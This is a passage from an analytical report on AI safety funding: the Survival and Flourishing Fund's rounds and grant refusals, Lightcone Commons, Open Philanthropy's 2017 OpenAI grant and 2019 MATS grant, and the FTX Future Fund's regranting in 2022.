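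### The growth of SFF and the 2026 round

SFF reports the following annual totals. The figures up to 2025 come from the Longterm Wiki's copy, and the 2026 figure comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ million | 2 | 5 | 20 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |

The announcements of individual rounds don't always add up to these figures. For 2023 they total about $42 million, probably because SFF included $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Habryka's team ran with Tallinn as the largest funder. For 2024 they total only $24 million. The rest presumably went through other channels, such as a committee that SFF set up that year to make grants without applications. Some of the money goes to causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes about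 $29 million of that year's $34 million main round to AI.

No main SFF round has finished below its advance estimate, and every one since late 2022 has finished above it. SFF may estimate cautiously, but a donor who sees what the next million dollars would buy before deciding whether to give it may well give more than planned. Seeing this in advance is the main thing the S-process offers a donor that an ordinary foundation doesn't.

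The 2026 Main Round recommended $63.1 million in 115 grants, more than double the top of its estimated range. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had stopped funding some areas in 2024, joined as a second funder with $29.0 million. Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, had both funded a round announced in the first half of 2021 (SFF, 2021), so the bulletin is wrong to call this the first SFF round with more than one funder. Moskovitz's arrival was still a big change, because he is paying almost half.

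SFF had split the panel into a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. It expected the Freedom Track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but the track recommended $31.2 million. Recommendations came to $13.5 million from the Main Track, which had twice as many recommenders, $8.0 million from the Fairness Track and $10.4 million from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

A label like "freedom" is a poor guide to where the money went. In 2025 the same track overshot the same estimate with $14.0 million, but only $1.1 million of the whole round went to applications that had asked to be considered on grounds of freedom alone. Recommenders on every track could fund anything eligible. The totals mostly reflect how much the funders chose to defer to each track's recommenders, and in 2026 the funders evidently thought highly of the three on the Freedom Track.

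### Recommended grants that SFF did not make

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, takes responsibility for the grants it helps to make and can refuse to handle them. In 2026 it used this power so much that it upset many of the people involved. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote in September that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also acknowledged that SFC had not gone ahead with some applications its evaluators recommended.

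Part of the trouble came from a new panel of outside organisations. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC invited groups it had funded or worked with to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants where it saw a real risk of harm, and nine groups took part. Early messages to Speculators and recommenders described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. SFC now says this was wrong, that the opinions were only advice, and that Ashkie takes responsibility for the mistake.

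The arrangement is awkward even as advice, because SFC asked some grantees for their views on other applicants to the same fund. Of the four members who have agreed to be named, three (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received recommendations of between $289,000 and $919,000 in SFF's 2025 round. SFC tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the funders can see who gave which, so an applicant can't identify and answer an objection from a competitor.

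Habryka gave Chen a harsher account. He said that SFF had blocked Speculation Grants to all advocacy organisations, including about 25 groups that had expected the money, and guessed that the delayed grants totalled between $3 million and $10 million. He also objected to a rule against funding anyone who appears to advocate violence, because he thought SFF would apply it so broadly that people would be afraid to speak. Habryka was planning a rival platform at the time, so he had a reason to emphasise SFF's faults. But Ashkie's own statement confirms the delays and unfilled recommendations, though not his numbers.

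SFC has explained its reasons in general terms, saying it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. A funder can reasonably refuse such work, but the line between forceful advocacy and inflaming the debate isn't obvious. Tallinn's published priorities include off-switches, speed limits and veto committees for AI, which somebody has to argue for in public.

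In October SFF also withdrew a recommendation to an independent researcher because of his public statements, after it had already announced the grant.

### How far the S-process spreads decisions

The Herfindahl calculation that measures concentration among funders also works for recommenders. In 2025 one donor funded the whole round, which had the equivalent of 9.6 equally influential recommenders. This figure assumes that the recommenders on each track directed equal amounts and that the Synthetic Mean Recommender's money is credited equally to all twelve. It is an upper limit, because any inequality within a track lowers it. In 2026 Moskovitz's arrival raised the equivalent number of donors from one to two, but the equivalent number of recommenders fell to 8.4 because so much money went through the Freedom Track. If that track's three members directed equal amounts, each directed about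 $11 million, or 18% of the round.

The S-process spreads judgement across a dozen people from different backgrounds who disagree in their scores, and an applicant needs to convince only one or two of them. At Coefficient Giving, which provides most of the field's grant money, an applicant has to convince the staff who cover its area. Some of SFF's past grants, such as those for longevity research and for giving rivers legal rights, would probably have struggled to pass a committee that needed broad agreement.

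Tallinn both picks the panel and decides how much each member counts. He chooses recommenders he respects, who don't necessarily agree with him, and SFF says they are free to go outside his priorities. Still, people he doesn't think to invite have no input in the software. Some recommenders also serve repeatedly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and the technology ethicist Nell Watson, both of whom are also Speculators, sat on the Freedom Track in 2024, according to SFF (2024), and again in 2025.

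SFF still depends on Tallinn's fortune. If he had stopped giving in 2025, its recommenders would have had no money to allocate, however varied their views. SFF has tried to reduce this risk for its grantees. Since 2025 it has made some awards as matching pledges, which pay out only when the recipient raises money from others, at rates such as one dollar for every two raised or three dollars for every one. About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, or 28%, took this form, including $1.4 million of the amount recommended for MIRI. SFF also publishes a list of grants its recommenders would have made with a larger budget, so that other donors can fund them.

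Matching pledges push grantees to look for a second donor, which is useful because many of them depend on one. They work less well if the second donor would have given anyway. In a field this small, the outside money may also come from one of the same few donors. One reader of Habryka's plans pointed out that a Coefficient grant could trigger a matching pledge that Moskovitz had also funded.

SFF's grants are also fairly small, averaging about $390,000 in 2025 and $550,000 in 2026. The largest listed for 2025 was $2.0 million, to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. An average grant can cover most of the budget of a group of five or ten people, or keep the group going if it loses another funder, but it can't replace the main funder of an organisation the size of Redwood Research.

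### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's alternative opened in July 2026. According to Habryka (2026) in *Lightcone Commons*, the platform keeps the core of the S-process and is open to anyone who gives away more than $100,000 a year. Each donor ranks the evaluators (the platform's word for recommenders) or the applicants directly, and sees where the money would go before committing any.

The platform also keeps SFF's basic method of sharing costs. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount both would fund. The donor willing to fund more pays the rest alone. For example, if a donor with an $8 million budget would fund a project up to $100,000 and a donor with a $2 million budget would fund it up to $150,000, the larger donor pays $80,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller donor pays $20,000. The smaller donor also pays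 the remaining $50,000, for a total of $70,000. This removes some of the incentive to hold back and hope that somebody else pays.

Habryka dropped several features of SFF that he disliked. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant, evaluators don't need to look at every application, and neither donors nor evaluators can block a grant that another donor wants to make. The platform can decline to process a payment through its own legal entities, but the donor can still pay the recipient directly. Under SFF's 2026 rules, by contrast, SFC's refusal could stop a grant that recommenders had endorsed, at least within the round.

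The first round had a wider set of donors than SFF has ever had. At launch, Tallinn was offering $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million. Two anonymous donors were expected to give at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each. Two individuals were adding smaller amounts. On those figures, Tallinn and Moskovitz would supply 62% of the money, and the funding would be as concentrated as if four donors had given equal amounts. The round has since grown to an expected $45 million, and the platform no longer publishes most donors' amounts, so the final shares could be quite different.

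Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants. The platform takes 3% and the evaluator who recommended the grant takes 2%, so an evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000. These payments should help recruit people who couldn't otherwise spend weeks reading applications, but they also give evaluators a reason to recommend what the largest donors already like. SFF's Speculators have a similar incentive through their budgets, though they don't personally receive any of the money.

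The choice of evaluators remains fairly narrow, and Habryka picks all of them except those whom donors bring. At least six of the fifteen confirmed by November 2026 had already served SFF as recommenders or Speculators: Mowshowitz, Soares, Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Habryka. A group that had failed to interest these six through SFF could try the other nine on the new platform, and any evaluator a new donor brought.

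## Two Open Philanthropy grants: OpenAI in 2017 and MATS in 2019

SFF's grants have averaged around half a million dollars in recent years. One of Open Philanthropy's early grants was far larger than that, and another was much smaller. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory fifteen months old. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to some students who thought there should be a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Their side project became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme that now takes around 100 people per cohort. Coefficient Giving presents the MATS grant as one of its best early bets, while people still disagree about whether the OpenAI grant did more harm than good.

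### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

The $30 million was general support, paid at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it cared more about the seat than about what OpenAI would do with the money. It expected the funding itself to be good, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

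Open Philanthropy thought a few organisations in industry would be essential to making AI safe, because they were trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) and employed some of the best researchers. It expected that safety research would be easier to do there, and that other scientists would take the subject more seriously if these organisations did. In 2017 only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted the description. OpenAI was also in San Francisco, like Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy believed it shared the values of OpenAI's leaders.

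Open Philanthropy had earlier disagreed with OpenAI on one point. OpenAI launched with the idea of distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy suspected that labs might have to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI had moved towards this view.

Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised by the size of the grant. Its main argument was that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk, so a place inside OpenAI would be very valuable. OpenAI also had other income, so the grant wouldn't make it too dependent on one funder. Open Philanthropy admitted that this was less true of its other grantees in the field.

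The prediction that OpenAI would be important has held up very well. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI valued its nonprofit's stake in the business at $130 billion in October 2025. But how useful a board seat there is depends on what its holder can do with it.

OpenAI originally approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership and general support, which OpenAI could spend on whatever it liked. In 2018 the nonprofit spent $51 million, including $30.6 million on cloud computing.

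Karnofsky also had close personal ties to the grantee. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and reasonably counted the existing relationships as a reason to expect good communication. But it also said that its view of which labs were leading rested "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", without saying whether those advisers included the two who worked at OpenAI. The view turned out to be right, but disclosing the ties did not make the advice more independent.

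OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the 2017 grant before it was published. The explanation does not mention the risk that the money would speed up AI development, which later became the main objection to the grant.

### How much the money mattered

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced $1 billion in commitments from its backers, so on paper Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant added only 3%. Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal. He thought it was getting an endorsement from the largest funder in AI safety, which was presenting itself as a supporter of OpenAI's whole project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

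OpenAI's nonprofit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, a small part of the promised $1 billion, according to the tax filings behind TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI (2024) published an email in which Musk urged the other founders to announce the $1 billion figure and promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. He gave about $38 million, by his own testimony in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Good Ventures, which paid the Open Philanthropy grant, supplied 23% of the nonprofit's total. Only Musk and an anonymous source that used a Silicon Valley donor-advised fund are known to have given as much.

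The money also came when OpenAI was short of funds. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped in to cover salaries and running costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later testified that the organisation was running "on a shoestring". In 2018 it hoped to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, which lists Good Ventures among the major donors. Another was Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, so two of the three fortunes behind AI safety philanthropy were helping to fund OpenAI.

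Good Ventures paid the grant in three instalments, in 2017, 2018 and 2019. By July 2019, when Microsoft invested about $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, Good Ventures had paid $20 million or $30 million, enough to cover five to seven months of OpenAI's spending at the 2018 rate. Without the grant or a replacement for it, OpenAI would have had to find outside investors that much earlier or do less research in the meantime.

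Dustin Moskovitz thinks OpenAI would have found investors without the grant. In a March 2023 online exchange quoted by TechCrunch, he wrote, "My hope is we actually slowed acceleration by participating". He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at effectively zero. He thought the most likely alternative was that OpenAI would have raised a round and become a for-profit company earlier, and the next most likely was that its original backers would have given more.

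His critics replied that frontier research depends partly on luck, and money buys more attempts. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a result that impresses large investors. A lab with $100 million then has a 63% chance of at least one such result, and a lab with $130 million has a 73% chance. Under those assumptions, the grant would have raised OpenAI's chance of such a result by ten percentage points, and without one OpenAI might have raised less from Microsoft, or raised it later. Moskovitz rejected the analogy. He had sat on the board of another AI lab, Vicarious, and had seen investors provide funding on the basis of an exciting story and modest progress.

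Reid Hoffman's behaviour supports Moskovitz's view. Hoffman's foundation gave OpenAI several million dollars and then invested $50 million in the for-profit arm, so at least one backer could have replaced the whole grant and had already shown he would step in. OpenAI's failure to raise even half of its 2018 target is evidence against Moskovitz's view. The grant probably gave OpenAI a few extra months at a difficult moment, but nobody can say with much confidence whether those months slowed or sped up the race to build advanced AI.

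### What the board seat changed

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He intended to argue for alignment research, for early analysis of the policy problems that AI would raise, and for good basic research. He also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

What Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board is hard to judge from outside. Moskovitz said Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and got other leaders to spend time on them, but that a board member's influence is difficult to prove and legal limits might prevent people from sharing the details. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky said the grant had brought benefits by making Open Philanthropy part of OpenAI's early decisions. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set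 some important precedents and took the risks more seriously than whatever company would have existed in its place. He said it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI was good or bad for the world.

Both men had approved of the grant, so their testimony counts for less than an outsider's would. OpenAI also created its for-profit arm and accepted Microsoft's money, two of its most consequential decisions, while Karnofsky sat on the board. He may have improved the terms or made no difference.

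The two main defences of the grant, that the money barely affected OpenAI and that the board seat was valuable, are also in tension. If OpenAI barely needed the money, it's unclear why it would have traded influence for it. Moskovitz's answer is that it didn't really make a trade. He remembered Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy said no, and pointed out that young companies routinely give board seats to their larger investors. That resolves the tension but weakens the case for the grant, because a seat on such friendly terms might have come with only $5 million, or with the safety research funding that OpenAI first asked about.

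Karnofsky gave up his board seat in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother Dario launch Anthropic, a direct competitor. Open Philanthropy had disclosed its director's tie to the Amodei family in 2017.

Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy and by then at Georgetown University, joined the board in September 2021. Loeber infers in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Karnofsky chose her as his successor. That's plausible but unconfirmed, and she was qualified for the job in her own right. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Altman. Within days he returned as chief executive, and she left the board.

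If Loeber is right, the 2017 grant influenced who had a vote in the decision to fire Altman. Some people thought at the time that the firing might prove to be either a terrible blunder or one of the best things the board had ever done. Altman returned with a friendlier board, so the people who most wanted outside oversight of OpenAI ended up with less of it. Some critics therefore accept the purchase of the seat but object that the safety field let something so valuable go without much of a fight, first in 2021, when Open Philanthropy's claim to a seat seems to have lapsed, and again in 2023.

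The endorsement that Ben Hoffman worried about may have mattered more than the money or the seat. Open Philanthropy's support signaled to people who cared about AI risk that OpenAI was a respectable place to work, and a number of them went there. One defender of the grant guessed in 2023 that these people had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, far more than $30 million could have done. The same person thought that most of them would have joined anyway and that their influence on OpenAI was probably worth it. Readers who accept the guess about speed but doubt the influence will disagree.

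### The student side project

The students who received the $250,000 were affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Their first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. According to a March 2026 letter by Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, MATS now runs several cohorts a year, employs a few dozen people full time, and admits 4% to 7% of applicants. Berger used it as his main example of an AI safety grant that didn't look especially promising when it was made.

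Berger also wrote that more than 80% of MATS alumni now work full time in AI safety and security, a figure that comes from MATS itself. Five months earlier, Coefficient Giving had cited the figure as the 80% of alumni who "go on to work" in the field. That could include people who have since left, so the two statements measure different things, and it is unclear which one MATS meant.

Berger mentions in a footnote that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. That was six years after the first grant, so it can't have affected that decision, but it gives him a personal stake in the programme's reputation.

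The 80% figure is weak evidence of the programme's effect. MATS rejects more than nine in ten applicants, and those it accepts are presumably talented and already keen on the subject, so many would have entered the field without it. Suppose 80 of every 100 fellows now work on AI safety. The programme added 25 people if 55 of them would have done so anyway, but only five if 75 would have. Counting how many applicants who narrowly missed a place now work in the field would help estimate the difference.

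Some of the jobs would also have gone to other people without MATS. If a lab fills three of its ten safety posts with MATS alumni, the gain is only how much better those three are than the next best candidates. This matters less when employers can't find enough good people, as Coefficient's staff say is now the case in technical safety research.

MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies, which Berger counts as a success. Some critics of the OpenAI grant would disagree, because they object to safety-minded researchers lending their skills and reputations to those companies. Someone who thinks the OpenAI grant was a mistake for this reason should probably discount part of what MATS has achieved as well.

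### Estimating the difference a grant made

The effect of the $250,000 grant to MATS can be estimated as the value of the project multiplied by the chance that nobody else would have paid for it, plus something for the time saved if somebody else would have paid later. This is a better estimate than crediting the grant with everything the programme has done since, as Coefficient's account might lead readers to do.

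All the numbers that follow are invented, to show how the estimate works. Suppose that MATS has so far added 1,000 years of alignment work, counting only work that wouldn't have happened if the programme had never existed. Suppose there was a 30% chance that, without Open Philanthropy, the students would have found no money and dropped the idea. In the other 70% of cases another funder would have paid a year later, and the delay would have cost 150 years of work. The effect of the grant is then

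0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 150 = 300 + 105 = 405 years of work.

This is still too generous. MATS couldn't have grown on $250,000, and the later funding and staff would have done some good elsewhere if there had been no MATS to absorb them. If they would have achieved 60% as much in other projects, the loss without MATS falls from 1,000 years of work to 400, and the loss from a year's delay falls from 150 to 60. The effect of the first grant becomes

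0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 60 = 120 + 42 = 162 years of work.

That is about a sixth of the total that a reader of a success story might credit to the grant, but it is still a very large return on $250,000.

The 30% is the hardest number to estimate, and it depends on how many other funders the students could have tried. Suppose each funder would have had a one in three chance of agreeing, independently of the others.

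| Other funders the students could try | Chance that all refuse | Effect of the grant (years of work, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 400 |
| 1 | 67% | 290 |
| 3 | 30% | 160 |
| 10 | 2% | 70 |

The right-hand column also shows how much the field loses if a funder turns the students down. If a sole funder refuses a project this good, the field loses 400 years of work, compared with about 70, nearly all from delay, if ten others might fund it. In 2019 the students had few other possible funders. SFF gave away only $2 million in its first year, so a $250,000 award would have taken an eighth of its budget. The students' situation was probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

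The same reasoning applies to harmful projects. A sole funder is responsible for all the damage if it backs one, and prevents all of it by refusing. If there are ten other funders, refusing achieves very little because one of them will almost certainly back the project. A grantmaker with few peers can therefore do more good and more damage with the same money and quality of judgement.

Funders talk to one another and often ask the same experts, so when one rejects a project, the next is more likely to reject it too. Ten funders who think alike may give a project little more chance of funding than two or three who decide independently.

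The same arithmetic makes the effect of the OpenAI grant's money look smaller. Good Ventures covered perhaps six months of spending. If there was a one in three chance that nobody else would have made up the difference, the expected effect was about two months of OpenAI's work, even though the grant was 120 times larger than the one to MATS. But OpenAI had only a few board seats to give, and no other AI safety funder was likely to get one, so that part of the decision did depend on a handful of people at Open Philanthropy. They are largely responsible for whatever good or harm followed from it.

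### The grants nobody hears about

Coefficient's account of its record includes MATS because MATS succeeded. Berger calls that account, which staff compiled for the name change, a short summary of "our biggest wins". The appeal for more AI safety funders, published the month before, also lists wins, including tools for measuring dangerous capabilities, Epoch AI's data, and early research at Redwood.

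These are real achievements, and a funder has every right to advertise them, but a list of successes can't show how good the grantmaking was because it leaves out the grants that failed. Suppose Open Philanthropy had made 50 speculative grants of $250,000, of which one became MATS and the other 49 achieved nothing. It would have spent $12.5 million for the 162 years of work in the example, or about $77,000 per year of work. That's still a reasonable price for a researcher's time, but it is 50 times the roughly $1,500 suggested by the MATS grant alone.

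Berger's own description of the early grants makes it more important to know how many were made in total. If the most successful grants didn't look special at the time, grantmakers couldn't have picked them out in advance, and many similar-looking grants probably achieved little.

Funders also tend to claim too much credit for the successes they list. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015. Open Philanthropy was early, but so were Musk and Tallinn. Each could truthfully say that the field would be smaller without their money, but if each claimed all of the growth, the claims would add up to several times the actual growth.

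Refused projects are even harder to trace. A failed grant at least leaves a payment record and a recipient, whereas a rejected applicant may take a job in another industry and never mention the idea again. A former Coefficient grantmaker wrote in 2026 that proposals which plausibly deserved funding were regularly rejected, or sat in the queue too long, because there weren't enough staff to assess them. Nobody knows whether any of those proposals would have been as successful as MATS.

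Secrecy may distort the record in the other direction by keeping some of Coefficient's best work off its lists. The same grantmaker said that many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe in public, and Moskovitz said something similar about the OpenAI board. Outsiders cannot check these claims, and a funder with a poor record could say the same thing.

Coefficient has admitted to some mistakes. In the 2025 appeal, it said it had been slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It said it was catching up and was glad that another fund had been paying for some of that research in the meantime. This is more informative than a list of successes, because readers learn which decision was wrong and who made up for it.

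Open Philanthropy planned to review the OpenAI grant more systematically. It said in 2017 that it would do so informally each year and in more depth at the end of the three years, and it listed the questions it would ask. It wanted to know whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading labs, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. OpenAI is clearly still a leading lab. On agreement, the break between Altman and the directors who fired him is a bad sign, though Karnofsky had left the board by then. Whether the grant was a good idea depends on whether the partnership made a concrete difference, and only people who were directly involved could answer that.

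Choosing the questions in advance is a good habit because it stops a funder from picking the measure of success after seeing the results. A proper retrospective would do this for a whole year of grants. A funder could take every AI safety grant it made in 2019, plus a random sample of the proposals it rejected, and pay an independent evaluator to find out what became of the applicants. That would probably cost less than the first grant to MATS, and it would estimate how often grants like that one succeed.

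## The FTX Future Fund's nine months of grantmaking

Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Foundation, launched the FTX Future Fund in late February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety was one of about ten areas the fund covered. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give up to $1 billion, while SFF gave $16 million in all of 2022. Four months after it opened, the fund published a breakdown of all its grants so far, along with its staff's opinion of what had gone badly.

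Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, was the chief executive. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, worked with him from the start, as did Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit had joined by June. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and the FTX executives Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. All four donors' fortunes depended on the same business. When it went bankrupt in November, the five staff resigned and the fund closed.

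### Three ways of giving money away

Beckstead's team wanted to find out how to give away large sums quickly, so they treated 2022 as a test of different methods.

The first method was regranting, which the fund tried because large funders don't always hear about the best opportunities. According to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, its call for volunteers, the fund began with 21 regrantors and favored people without easy access to money. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. More than 50 others could recommend grants but had no budget. The staff assigned people to the two groups partly at random.

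A regrantor found a project, agreed on the details with the recipient and sent in a recommendation. Fund staff checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, and approved it unless they saw a problem. In one case, a regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down an offer from a law firm.

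The second method was an open call, which anyone could apply to in the three weeks up to 21 March. The staff also found some projects themselves and funded them directly, much as Open Philanthropy does.

These totals come from *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Grants | Share of grants | Money ($m) | Share of money | Average grant | AI grants | AI money ($m) |
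|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 64% | 31 | 23% | $185,000 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | 26% | 27 | 20% | $390,000 | 15 | 5 |
| Staff-led | 25 | 10% | 73 | 55% | $2.9 million | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 262 | | 132 | | $504,000 | 76 | 20 |

### Who decided

Regrantors made most of the grants, but the staff directly decided about three quarters of the spending. Four staff-led awards (to Longview Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the vaccine company HelixNano and the Atlas Fellowship, which gives scholarships to high school students) came to about $44 million, more than all 168 regrants together. The staff also chose the winners of the open call.

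They also made the final decisions on the remaining quarter. One person who could recommend grants but had no budget later reported that the fund had approved 11 of 21 recommendations, worth only 32% of the money requested, so the rejected ones must have been more than twice as large on average. Regrantors with their own budgets probably had an easier time getting grants approved.

Beckstead and colleagues estimated that they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion any special weight. The other 20%, around $6 million or 5% of the fund's total, depended on the regrantor's judgment. But they thought they would never have heard of most of the regrants on their own. So regranting gave the fund many more people looking for projects but changed its standards for choosing them only a little.

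The pay scheme probably pushed in the same direction. Regrantors earned more for making more and better grants, and part of their pay depended on whether the staff later funded the same projects. SFF's Speculators face a similar incentive. One person whom a regrantor approached got the impression that the regrantor was mostly guessing what the staff would accept.

Regrantors moved $11 million of the $20 million in AI, compared with about 18% of the money in other areas. However, $5 million of the $11 million was a single grant to Ought, a nonprofit building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. That grant was larger than the "few million" at the top of the budget range, so the staff were probably more involved than usual. The other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000.

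### What the staff learned from each method

The staff liked regranting best. It took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, and few of the grants looked wasteful to them, though they thought it was too early to be sure. By June, the programme had used less than a third of its $100 million, and more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, which suggests that many had no projects in mind.

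The open call disappointed the Future Fund's staff. It brought in more than 1,700 applications and took about twice as long as they had hoped. Most applications had little to do with the fund's goals. Some asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, though the staff had wanted projects that would start small and could grow later. They had also hoped to attract technology entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, but most of the good applications came from people inside it or already working on the same problems.

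An applicant's success depended heavily on the first reviewer. Reviewers gave 20% of applications a score of at least six out of ten, and the fund supported 18% of those, or about 60 projects. It supported fewer than a dozen of the roughly 1,350 applications with lower scores, which is less than 1%. The figures would look much the same whether the first reviewers were right nearly every time or later readers simply trusted their scores.

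Some readers doubted that the call fairly tested whether outsiders would apply. Three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to design an organisation. One reader who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and knew people in effective altruism didn't hear about the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed.

Administrators at several universities publicly asked for the foundation's legal name, address or charitable status, which they needed before they could submit a proposal. The University of California, Irvine couldn't confirm that the foundation was a registered charity and said it would have to charge its full overhead rate, but the fund capped university overheads at 10%. The fund had copied that cap from Open Philanthropy, whose grantees already knew how it worked.

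The comparison also covers only staff time. If each applicant spent ten hours on the form, the open call took 17,000 hours of applicants' time, or more than eight years of full-time work, which makes the open call look even worse. Regrantors' hours would count against regranting, but nobody published a figure for them.

The staff-led grants were a good use of time, as expected, though the staff thought the best of them would largely have found funding anyway. The staff planned to review regranting more systematically after the trial ended in October, but FTX collapsed in November.

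### Secret regrantors and shared offices

The fund didn't publish its regrantors' names. When a reader asked for a list in the comments on the June update, others defended the secrecy. They said applicants would swamp the regrantors or tailor proposals to each one, and that one careless regrantor might then fund something harmful. Another reader said a former grantmaker had quit partly because so many people were sucking up to them.

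That reader also listed drawbacks of secrecy, including nepotism, weak accountability and people socialising in the right San Francisco Bay Area circles in the hope of meeting a regrantor. He thought the open call had made up for this, since anyone could apply. But by July the call had closed, the staff had no plans for another in the next couple of months, and they had shut the public forms for suggesting grants. This left people without connections to the fund no obvious way to reach it. Manifund's later programme publishes each regrantor's name and their reasons for each grant.

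Personal ties were easier to see in the staff-led grants. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) noted that Longview, which received $15 million, listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, received $13.9 million. Together the two grants made up 22% of the fund's spending by June. The update describes how the staff checked regrantors for conflicts of interest but mentions no check on the staff's own grants, though there may have been one.

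*Why People Use Burner Accounts*, an anonymous critique of how effective altruists get funding, objected to the fund sharing an office with its grantees. The fund's staff worked in Constellation, a Bay Area office run by Redwood Research, alongside staff from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Atlas Fellowship and Lightcone, the team behind LessWrong. The last three received about $21 million in staff-led grants. This doesn't show that the grants were favours, since organisations with good reputations tend to get both desks and grants. But sharing an office probably meant that the fund's staff and those of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, heard about many of the same projects from the same people.

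### What was new in the AI grants

By June, 15% of the fund's spending had gone to AI, less than it spent on either the effective altruism movement ($34 million) or protection against pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million). McAleese gives a higher estimate for AI safety, $32 million from February to the start of August.

New grants in July can explain some of the $12 million gap. Between the June update and 1 September, the fund's total across all causes rose by $28 million, to $160 million. If AI had kept its 15% share, it would have gained about $4 million. The fund's staff and regrantors may have turned sharply towards AI that summer, but a good part of the difference is probably due to McAleese counting some grants that the fund had filed under other headings, such as support for talented students.

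Both figures are for money awarded, which can be more than the money paid. For example, the fund had pledged $7.5 million to the statistics website Our World in Data, but the site's director told Kahn that the trustees had turned the money down. *Future Fund*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the fund's grants at only about $100 million. Even $20 million for AI safety would be more than SFF gave to all causes that year.

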